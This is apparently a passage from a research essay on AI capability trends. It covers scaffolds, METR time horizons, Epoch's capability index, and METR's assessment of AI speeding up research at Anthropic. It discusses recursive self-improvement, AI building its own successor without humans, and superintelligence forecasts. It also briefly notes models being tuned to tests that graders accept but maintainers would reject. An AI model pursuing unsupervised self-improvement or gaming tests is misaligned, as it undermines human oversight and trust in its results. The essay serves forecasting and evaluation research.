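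Gai and colleagues prove that a model with a fixed number of layers can't solve this problem on every map if it writes only a short chain of reasoning. The proof relies on the widely believed conjecture that NL, the class of problems containing this one, isn't part of TC⁰, the class such a model can compute. Longer reasoning can avoid this limit. In a separate arithmetic experiment, a model that wrote out enough steps matched and then beat a scaffolded model with a shorter chain.

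A model therefore usually has to be larger or reason for longer to absorb a scaffold, so when a scaffold's benefit shrinks, as on code repair, that is a sign that the models have improved. The inference is weaker for frontier models, which may have enough spare capacity to absorb a simple scaffold without growing. In the experiments, a model of unchanged size could also learn a very simple scaffold that deletes the last few tokens and tries again.

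Zhang and colleagues doubt that better models will make scaffolds unnecessary. They point out that Anthropic has redesigned parts of Claude Code as its models improved, rather than removing them, and that an agent always needs something to feed the results of its actions back to it. They are right about some parts of a scaffold. A model can learn to plan a repair, but it still needs software to run the tests. The continued need for such parts isn't evidence that the model is failing to improve.

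Developers can also train a model and its scaffold together. Barbaste and colleagues cite an early example, Lingma SWE-GPT, which was trained jointly with the process it uses for software work. Joint training complicates every experiment in this section. A model trained in its developer's scaffold may do badly in a neutral one because it was trained to work differently, and an outsider could then credit the developer's scaffold with gains that came from training. This could explain why GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in Codex CLI and 51.3% in CORE-Agent.

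But a developer's own scaffold doesn't always have the advantage. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Claude Code and 76.4% in Meta-Harness, a scaffold that a coding agent had optimized. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.4% in Google's Gemini CLI and 80.2% in TongAgents. The higher scores may come partly from tuning the scaffolds for the benchmark, whereas Claude Code and Gemini CLI have to work for ordinary users.

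### What better scaffolds and larger teams can add

A scaffold can raise scores by making a model succeed more often at tasks it already solves sometimes, or by letting it solve tasks it otherwise couldn't. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) separated these effects by giving agents many attempts at each task and counting the tasks they solved at least once.

On LawBench, a test of predicting criminal charges, an optimized scaffold raised a 20-billion-parameter model's single-attempt success rate by 25 percentage points, putting it 16 points ahead of a 120-billion-parameter model in the basic scaffold. With 64 attempts per task, the scaffold's gain shrank to 3 points and the larger model moved ahead, 60% to 56%, so the scaffold had mostly made the small model more reliable.

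Scaffolds expanded what a model could do when they gave it access to new information. For one question about a film producer, the basic scaffold kept repeating the same search, and the model failed all 128 times. The optimized scaffold searched for a name the model had just found, and the model answered correctly 122 times. But on the hardest questions in two benchmarks, no optimized scaffold beat the basic scaffold with a larger model or longer reasoning. If this holds for frontier models, better scaffolds couldn't sustain progress on hard tasks for long without better models.

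Teams of agents are also a kind of scaffold, and the results for small teams are mixed. On ProgramBench, Hu and colleagues let a main agent delegate work to subagents with specific jobs, such as studying the existing program's behavior or comparing outputs. This raised scores by 5.9 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 4.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Subagents with general roles, such as architect or tester, lowered both models' scores and increased DeepSeek's input text by 52%.

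In Starace's experiment, the team of planner, actor and rater beat ReAct by 19 to 28 points with the Claude models on harder questions, but by only 6 with Gemini and 2 with GPT-5.5. The difference in tools also affects these comparisons. Nadgir and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on CORE-Bench with different limits on the number of subagents it could use at a time. It scored 94.9% with a limit of one, 97.4% with three, 92.3% with six and 97.4% with nine. These scores show no trend, but they were so close to the maximum that there was little room for one.

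None of these experiments used hundreds or thousands of agents, and the gains could be larger or smaller at that scale. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 independent attempts. A single agent will almost certainly fail, but at least one of 10,000 agents will almost certainly succeed. The team can then solve the problem dependably if it has a reliable way to pick out the correct answer, such as a proof checker or a set of tests. Without one, it can't reliably find the correct answer among thousands of wrong ones.

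This would be a large practical gain but not a new kind of gain, because the model could already solve the problem occasionally. It is longer reasoning done in parallel, and every added agent uses more compute. A team would add something new if its members built on one another's partial results and solved problems that independent attempts never solve. To show this, researchers would have to compare a team with a set of independent agents that has the same model, tools and total compute. Without that comparison, even impressive mathematical results from large teams can't establish that working together adds something new.

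## Capability trends over time

If L2 were true and all known inputs were running out, overall progress should slow however developers rearranged their spending. The two best-known measures of overall progress are Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon. METR also has an index, the METR Capability Index (MCI).

### How the two measures work

A single benchmark is useful only for a short time, because models score near zero when it is new and near 100% a few years later. The ECI joins many benchmarks into one scale. It assumes that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

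expected score = σ(α·(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ is an S-curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when C = D.

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and an α of 0.1, a model with a capability of 130 should score 27%, and models at 140, 150, 160 and 170 should score 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. Above about 160, the benchmark barely separates models, so comparing them takes harder benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, which works as long as enough models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the gap doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

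METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and ran models on the same tasks. For each model, it fitted an S-curve to the success rate against the logarithm of the time people took. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve reaches a 50% success rate. The model itself may need only minutes for a task of that length.

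For example, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours might succeed at 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. On that curve, it would reach 80% success only on tasks of about 24 minutes, so the horizon is much shorter for someone who needs dependable results.

### Faster progress since 2024

The best ECI score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, an acceleration of 90% by Epoch AI's estimate. These are some of the leading scores up to the end of 2025:

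| Model | Date | ECI score | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 | 104 to 122 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 115 to 133 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.3 | 117 to 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 140 to 144 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 | 144 to 149 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed by definition |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 152 to 158 |

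The early scores are too uncertain to compare the rate of progress before and after April 2024. The measured rate rises about fourfold, from 4 points a year to 17, but GPT-3.5's interval covers 18 points, twice its measured distance from GPT-4 Turbo.

In April 2026 Epoch AI checked whether the acceleration also appears on other measures. Its researchers used the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning programming. They fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a single straight line to one that reaches infinity on a finite date, and judged each curve by how well it predicted later results left out of the fit, mainly those from the following six months.

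On the first three measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. The steeper slope is stronger evidence against L2 than the initial jump, which could have been a one-time gain. Several other accelerating curves also predicted individual measures well, so the study can't determine the exact rate.

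WeirdML V2 was the exception, with a single straight line fitting its results best. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that RL training has not focused on. A speed-up would also have been easy to miss, since only about a year of results predates reasoning models.

The ECI's upper edge can also hide differences between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, at different times, but nostalgebraist points out that "the frontier" didn't speed up twice. The frontier follows whichever company leads at the time, so it can look smooth while individual companies speed up or stall.

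### METR's figures for 2026

METR originally estimated that time horizons were doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year. In January 2026, it moved to a new set of tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models (METR 2026). Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, so the change of tasks didn't overturn the earlier results.

In January 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon at around five hours, Cotra predicted that the leading model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. By March the estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, and Cotra considered the January forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

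METR published its next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. It describes tests relevant to AI research, including new, much longer tasks. According to its full title, these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months, citing The Information for both figures.

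Starting from five hours in November 2025, a doubling time of seven months would have led to about 16 hours a year later. A doubling time of 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year, would have led to about 50 hours. A 40-hour work week is much closer to the second figure. The comparison is loose because the five-hour figure comes from the older tasks.

The size of the acceleration depends on the baseline years. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 is a 94% increase in speed, whereas Epoch AI found a 40% increase in the speed of METR's trend and dated the increase to October 2024. Under L2, doubling times would get longer, and neither estimate shows that.

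### Why the indexes didn't follow OpenAI's loss

Cotra and Denain estimate that OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall about seven times as fast in February 2026. Techkoll reports that METR finds no matching break in the ECI or the MCI. This is a simple test of L2, since an index that stays on its trend isn't slowing. The lack of a break is still odd, because loss should be related to capability. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

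The ECI trend shows no break, though a rough calculation suggests that one should have been easy to see. GPT-4.5 scored 7.4 points higher on the ECI than the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, and its loss was 0.028 lower. At that rate, a fall in loss of 0.156 a year should by itself add about 41 points a year to the best score, which had been rising by about 17. The estimate depends on a single pair of models with wide error margins, but even half the effect would have roughly doubled the index's pace. Another company now leads, but that doesn't explain the missing break, because nostalgebraist finds that OpenAI's own ECI trend has been roughly straight since it sped up in 2024, as far as the sparse data show.

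Kinniment, Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation on December 5. According to Techkoll, they think models also differ in how effectively they use many output tokens, and that getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss barely changes. The ECI and the MCI both let models use output tokens flexibly, so their scores reflect both this skill and the base model's loss. METR published the idea as a research note, a format it describes as unfinished, less reviewed than its reports and not necessarily the view of the whole organization.

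The mechanism is plausible. Pretraining loss, which scores one token at a time, doesn't measure whether a model can write 50,000 tokens of its own reasoning, notice a mistake halfway through and try another approach. Invented numbers show how a steady index could then hide two unsteady inputs:

| Period | Points a year from better base models | Points a year from better use of tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
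| 2024 and 2025 | 2 | 13 | 15 |
| 2026 | 10 | 5 | 15 |

The second row is the difficulty, because the total could stay on a straight line only if progress in using tokens slowed at about the time pretraining sped up. That would be a coincidence unless the two changes were connected, for instance because OpenAI moved researchers and computing power from token use to pretraining. If progress in using tokens slowed because RL was producing smaller gains, the hypothesis would support L1 for RL, while the total would still contradict L2.

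At least two other explanations are possible. Reductions in loss may produce less capability than they used to, or the bend in the loss curve may come from the test data, as Ord suspects. Researchers could test METR's hypothesis against both by recomputing the ECI with reasoning switched off, or with the same small limit on output tokens for every model. If METR's hypothesis is correct, OpenAI's scores under that limit should be nearly flat through 2025 and then climb steeply. If either of the others is correct, the scores should show no break even with the limit.

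GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 would make a good first test because their losses are about equal. They should score about the same when both must answer immediately, and GPT-5.5 should score much higher when both can write at length. The test is imperfect because RL can improve short answers too, and a model trained to reason at length may do unusually badly when it isn't allowed to. Tracking how much each OpenAI model gains from ten times as many tokens would help with that. The gain should have risen quickly between successive models in 2024 and 2025, and more slowly in 2026.

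### How much the measurements can bear

The indexes may show no break partly because they are poor at detecting one. The best models score close to the maximum on many tests. The tasks behind METR's original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so a 12-hour horizon lies beyond nearly all of them. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of more than 12, which is as much as the current trend covers in 13 months. An interval this wide could easily hide a slowdown or speed-up of a few months.

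Adding longer tasks helps, but it requires knowing how long a person would need to complete them. Faisal reports that few people will spend a week or more on a test task, and that the human times in METR's new set are mostly estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined how much uncertainty in human times matters. METR averages the times of the people who succeeded at a task and treats the result as exact. ErnestScribbler let that average vary, counted the people who failed, and allowed for tasks that nobody had completed.

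Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would put a 3.6-month figure between about 3.2 and 4.0 months. The horizons themselves changed far more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be 17 hours or 92 hours.

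If every human time in the set were twice as long, every horizon would double and the trend would keep its slope. Only an error that grows with task length changes the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced such an error by giving the harder tasks to more skilled people, which the public data can't test. Those people would finish faster than a typical expert, so the long tasks would look shorter than they are and the true growth would be faster than the measured growth. Guessed times for the longest tasks could have the opposite effect if the guesses are too high.

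More fundamentally, neither scale has natural units. Going from five hours to 40 adds seven times as many hours as all earlier progress, but it is only three doublings, the same as going from 15 minutes to two hours. Whether progress looks explosive or steady depends on whether the reader treats each hour or each doubling as an equal step.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to test how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but elsewhere it rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of that time. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

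The flat stretch does not explain the recent acceleration, because leading models crossed it earlier. They already had horizons of about 50 minutes in early 2025. The longest horizons have since doubled between five and six times in less than two years, in a range where each doubling is a real increase in difficulty. Fithian's result therefore makes the recent acceleration harder to dismiss.

The ECI depends on a different assumption, that every benchmark follows the same S-curve apart from its difficulty and steepness. If the real curves differ, the ranking of models stays mostly correct, but the gaps between them become unreliable, and so does any slope calculated from those gaps. Benchmark designers also aim new tests at whatever current models find difficult, so the tests change as the models improve. This could affect both the ECI and the time horizon, which makes their agreement about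 2024 weaker confirmation than it seems. A modest change in either slope is therefore weak evidence. A return to the pace of 2023 would still be easy to detect, and none has appeared.

### Mathematics outside the benchmarks

Open problems in mathematics avoid several of these difficulties. There is no answer key that a model could have seen in training, nobody has to estimate how long a human would take, and there is no ceiling at 100%.

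In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The problem had been open for 80 years, so the model can't have been repeating a solution from its training data.

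One famous result could still be a lucky success among many unreported attempts. OpenAI's release of October 6 is better evidence because we know how many problems the model was given. According to Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model solved or made progress on 372 of them, or about 9%, so the share of complete solutions is lower.

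OpenAI posted the results as 722 manuscripts and withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

The model worked on most of these problems from a single prompt, without a person guiding it step by step, so the ability to find an approach came largely from the system itself. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that models have stalled and that scaffolds, the software around them, are making up for it. A single prompt doesn't indicate much about cost, because it can still start a very long and expensive piece of reasoning.

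These results measure capability at one point in time, but L2 is about how fast capability changes. To measure that, OpenAI could compare the 9% with the scores of its 2024 and 2025 models on the same 4,000 problems, using equal computing budgets. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether an earlier model would also have solved some of the 372 problems.

Finding a mathematical proof can require taste, persistence and an unexpected idea, even though checking it is mechanical. But people had chosen the problems and stated them precisely, and a correct proof settles the matter. A researcher deciding which question is worth a month of work has no precisely stated problem to start from and no equally decisive way to check the choice.

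### Work that is hard to check

METR's November update included a few tasks of this second kind. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said this didn't surprise him.

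Even so, models improved. Faisal writes that a year earlier METR had rated every model "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, while Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar". P3 predicts this improvement, but Newman's slow scenario, in which gains are confined to checkable problems, does not. The evidence comes from one task with a handful of human judges.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the strongest case that benchmark trends are a misleading guide to how AI performs on ordinary work. Benchmark tasks must be gradable by a program, so they tend to be tidy. Naam compared time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, real horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long for OpenAI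 and 41 times as long for Google.

A gap of this size looks worse than it is, because an 80% threshold is very sensitive to tasks that no model could complete. The model in the earlier example had a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. If 15% of its real assignments are impossible or too vague to complete, it has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon drops to five minutes. If 19% are impossible, that horizon drops below one minute, a 32-fold reduction with no change in the model. In a reply to critics, Naam discusses impossible tasks and the suggestion that Anthropic, which has published less data, may be far ahead.

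Naam's evidence about growth is more relevant to L2. From June to October, OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations did, and a constant share of impossible tasks wouldn't explain that. Staff may have given the models harder work as they improved, which would hold the success rate down. Progress may also be slower on messy work. Four months of data from one company can't distinguish these explanations, and METR has too few judgment tasks to estimate a doubling time for comparison. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

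## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The most specific version of the known-path reading holds that coding agents lead to automated AI research. Developers build an agent that can write and test software, use it to speed up their own research, and get a better agent sooner. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, describes the end point as a system that could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved, and puts the chance of this by the end of 2028 at 60% or more.

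### The loop and where it can stall

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three steps:

1. A more capable model does more research work.
2. That work, combined with computing power for experiments, adds up to more research effort.
3. More research effort produces a more capable model.

Step 1 stalls if some tasks are hard to automate. Newman calculates that AI must take over at least 90% of a researcher's work to increase their output tenfold.

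Step 2 stalls if researchers have more ideas than chips to test them on. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes two obstacles. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments researchers can run at once, and training each new model can take months. Better algorithms have made both experiments and training runs more efficient, so Forethought thinks further improvements might keep shortening both.

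Step 3 stalls if ideas become harder to find. Suppose that each time the total research done doubles, the efficiency of AI software doubles r times, and that doubling efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research. If r is above 1, efficiency doubles faster each time, even without new chips, but if r is below 1, progress slows unless the supply of chips grows.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

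Most of the evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research is inside the companies, and METR got unusual access to it at Anthropic. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data covered pretraining, RL, training compute, forecasts for a future model and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

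METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

The public part of the case rests on the AECI, Anthropic's capability index. Scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most fit the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models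 to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

A one-time jump alone no longer fits the AECI scores well, though it was a reasonable explanation earlier in the year. In spring 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Mythos Preview's high scores were probably a fluke or the result of an unusually large training run. He suggested checking whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend, and Anthropic's later unreleased models were above trend on the AECI. But in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.6 to 1.7 times the old one fits. dprkay suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached double the old rate only recently.

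METR's judgment about the cause is more subjective. It is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It thinks non-AI factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025, and guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026. Taken literally, this guess means that Anthropic would have been moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI and at twice its old pace with it, so AI multiplied the pace by about 1.7.

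Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's role. One researcher told METR that AI had led people to try many ideas they used to skip because each took a day or two to implement. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. dprkay quotes a third, who favored a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted.

Readers can't check METR's judgment. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Even full publication might not settle the matter, since METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer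 from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a commercial reason to make its research progress look fast. But Anthropic's public risk report in August had put the speed-up of its research below a factor of two, and METR, which also saw a private version, concluded that the public one understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

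### What a doubled pace requires of researchers

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. The argument is about effective compute. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines an increase in it between two models as the factor by which a developer would have had to scale up compute to match the newer model using the older model's algorithms.

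By Epoch AI's estimates, effective compute grows about 12-fold a year, with training compute contributing fourfold and better algorithms threefold. At twice that pace, it would grow 144-fold in a year, as much as it now grows in two. If training compute still grew only fourfold, algorithms would have to contribute 36-fold, which is 3.3 times their previous rate of progress on a logarithmic scale.

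Algorithmic progress needs both researchers and experiments. Cotra assumes for simplicity that they matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labor × compute for experiments)

With no extra compute for experiments, labor must therefore rise about 11-fold (3.3 squared). The table repeats the calculation for the whole range METR considers plausible. The calculation assumes that index scores rise in step with the logarithm of effective compute and that AI caused the entire acceleration.

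| Overall pace of progress | Rate of algorithmic progress needed | Labor speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.7 times | about 3 times |
| 2 times | 3.3 times | about 11 times |
| 3 times | 5.5 times | about 30 times |

Under Cotra's own assumptions, the required speed-up was four to nine times at the start of the acceleration and is perhaps ten times now, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. In Newman's slow scenario, AI at most doubles the speed of researchers, which would raise the overall pace by only about 18% under this formula. If METR is right about both the pace and its cause, Anthropic is already beyond that scenario.

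In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff said that their most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster, close to what the formula requires. This is weak support for the formula, because people are poor judges of such gains. METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. In the spring, staff estimated a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview, while Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated a 1.6-fold gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that for a true fourfold gain, AI would have to be as useful as making every employee work four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking.

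Measures of output have a similar weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Results on particular tasks are more convincing evidence for step 1. Claude succeeded on 76% of the hardest and vaguest coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months before, according to Tom's Hardware. In a recurring test of making training code run faster, Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up and Mythos Preview about a 52-fold one.

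A tenfold gain in labor is hard to reconcile with another of METR's findings, that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. AI would have to do at least 90% of the work while people still direct the crucial parts. That is possible if researchers have switched to projects that need a huge amount of routine engineering. Otherwise, either the acceleration is smaller than METR thinks or AI is responsible for less of it.

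### Getting more from each experiment

When chips are scarce, researchers can make progress by choosing more informative experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and Opus 5.5 drew the conclusions. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

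In Cotra's formula, getting 2.3 times as much from each chip has the same effect as having 2.3 times as many chips, and raises the rate of algorithmic progress by about half. So AI can make compute the bottleneck by supplying more labor, but it can also ease that bottleneck by getting more from each chip. People chose the eight tasks, so the result doesn't show that a model can decide which question is worth a month of a frontier developer's computing power.

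Opus 5.5 came out in September 2026, three doubling times after December 2025, so the best model in December 2025 would have been only about 30% as efficient as the best experts. Better choice of experiments therefore can't explain why Anthropic began to accelerate in late 2025. This fits METR's view that other factors were important then.

Davidson concludes that a doubling of the pace through extra labor rules out the strongest theories of a compute bottleneck, but that chips could still become the limit later. Some improvements may also work only in larger models, in which case developers would need larger training runs to find them. METR said it saw no bottlenecks ahead, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of them.

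### The AI Futures Project's new forecast

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts in its November 10 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the forecasters in the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The forecasters put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

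The forecast's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one lab's research. The forecast therefore isn't independent confirmation of findings like METR's, and it would be weaker if those findings were wrong.

The effect also depends on what happens after the pace of progress first doubles. At twice the old pace, a year's worth of progress takes six months. If each year's worth of progress doubles the pace again, the next two take three months and then six weeks, and ten years' worth fits into a single year. If the pace instead stays at double, the same progress takes five years. Cotra calls the first calculation a naive extrapolation and says that it implies superintelligence within a year. METR's estimate of the current pace is equally compatible with both scenarios.

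### A late effect of reinforcement learning?

nostalgebraist accepts that Anthropic has sped up but questions the reason. When OpenAI's pace doubled in 2024, nobody credited coding agents, which were still too weak to help much. Anthropic's later doubling looks much the same, so it is simpler to suppose that large-scale RL reached Anthropic later than to suppose that two different causes produced such similar breaks.

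OpenAI's later record supports this argument. If coding agents now double the pace of progress, OpenAI should have sped up a second time, but its ECI trend has stayed roughly straight. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) makes a related point using data that OpenAI published in November. OpenAI researchers' use of coding tools and tokens had risen by about 900% since July, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost leveled off. Grendel1209 concludes that these figures should lower confidence in METR's result. They could also mean that researchers are choosing better experiments, or that they lack the chips to run more.

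METR can partly reply that it saw Anthropic's internal data on RL and still attributed most of the current increase to AI. Mowshowitz points out that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not confirming its own forecast. METR and nostalgebraist may also disagree less than they seem to, since METR accepts that non-AI factors played a large role in late 2025. They differ mainly over what has kept the pace up since. The data that might settle this are redacted, and on the public evidence alone, nostalgebraist's explanation is at least as good as METR's.

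Even then, the acceleration would count against L2. Davidson observes that anyone who doubts AI's role needs another explanation for the faster progress. If research labor didn't grow much, each unit of research effort must have produced more progress than before.

### Whether the gains compound

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, agrees that AI is helping to improve itself and expects very rapid progress. But he doubts that this feedback loop will sustain itself, because each further gain takes more resources and ideas become harder to find. On the best data he had in September 2026, the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to do so.

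Suppose, for example, that a 10% improvement in AI speeds up research enough to bring a further 2%, which in turn brings 0.4%, and so on. The total improvement approaches 12.5%. If this feedback loop were five times as strong, every 10% would bring another 10%, and improvement would continue indefinitely. The weaker loop still makes AI better, but continued progress depends on outside inputs such as chips and staff.

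METR's assessment came after Naam's essay and affects only part of the argument. Davidson takes it as strong evidence that a moderate rise in capability brings a large rise in research labor, which makes step 1 stronger than he had thought. He changed his mind much less about whether extra labor can replace compute. Naam's estimate could therefore be too low even if the loop is too weak to run away. Naam also acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that his estimate needs better data.

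Naam challenges the AI Futures Project's earlier work more directly. At an 80% success rate, the original *AI 2027* scenario implied time horizons 111 times as long as those OpenAI measured in its staff's real work, and 114 times as long as Google's. Yet by Mowshowitz's estimate, METR's doubled pace is several months ahead of the same scenario. Both findings can hold because a model that needs frequent help with messy assignments may still save its users a lot of time.

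Ege Erdil thinks an intelligence explosion before 2029 is unlikely, and his median estimate for full automation is 2040. That is 13 years after the AI Futures Project expects AI to replace the best AI researchers, but AI research could be automated well before most other work. For Erdil to be right about the explosion, one of the three steps in the loop would have to stall soon.

### From AI research to general ability

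In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that AI research may well become automated but that this won't quickly produce general ability. His reason is that models get good at what they practice, and AI companies lack the data for them to practice most kinds of work. Code is an exception because the text of a program is the product itself. For most jobs, the available text only describes or comments on the work, so training on it is like trying to learn chess from commentary without seeing any games.

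Reed argues that even if automated researchers invented models that learn from far fewer examples, this wouldn't help where there are no examples at all. Simulations don't solve the problem either, since some information, such as what customers will buy, doesn't exist until somebody offers them a product. Without real feedback, developers would optimize for tests that don't measure what matters. Reed cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept.

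A model could also learn on the job, as people do. Reed doubts that researchers in an isolated data center could perfect such a method without varied real problems to test it on. This is the weakest part of his argument, because developers aren't isolated. They already sell their models to companies in many industries, which gives them such problems and some of the feedback they need. Reed accepts that widespread use would eventually provide the missing practice on real problems, so his objection is mainly about speed.

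METR's result covers only well-specified tasks, so it can't rebut Reed's argument. That argument conflicts with P3 only if the developers' target is AI that can do nearly everything, rather than AI that can do AI research.

### Measurements that would separate these accounts

| Measurement | Result if AI's help compounds | Result that would favor an objection |
|---|---|---|
| Pace at other developers with similar agents | OpenAI and Google speed up too | No second speed-up at OpenAI (nostalgebraist) |
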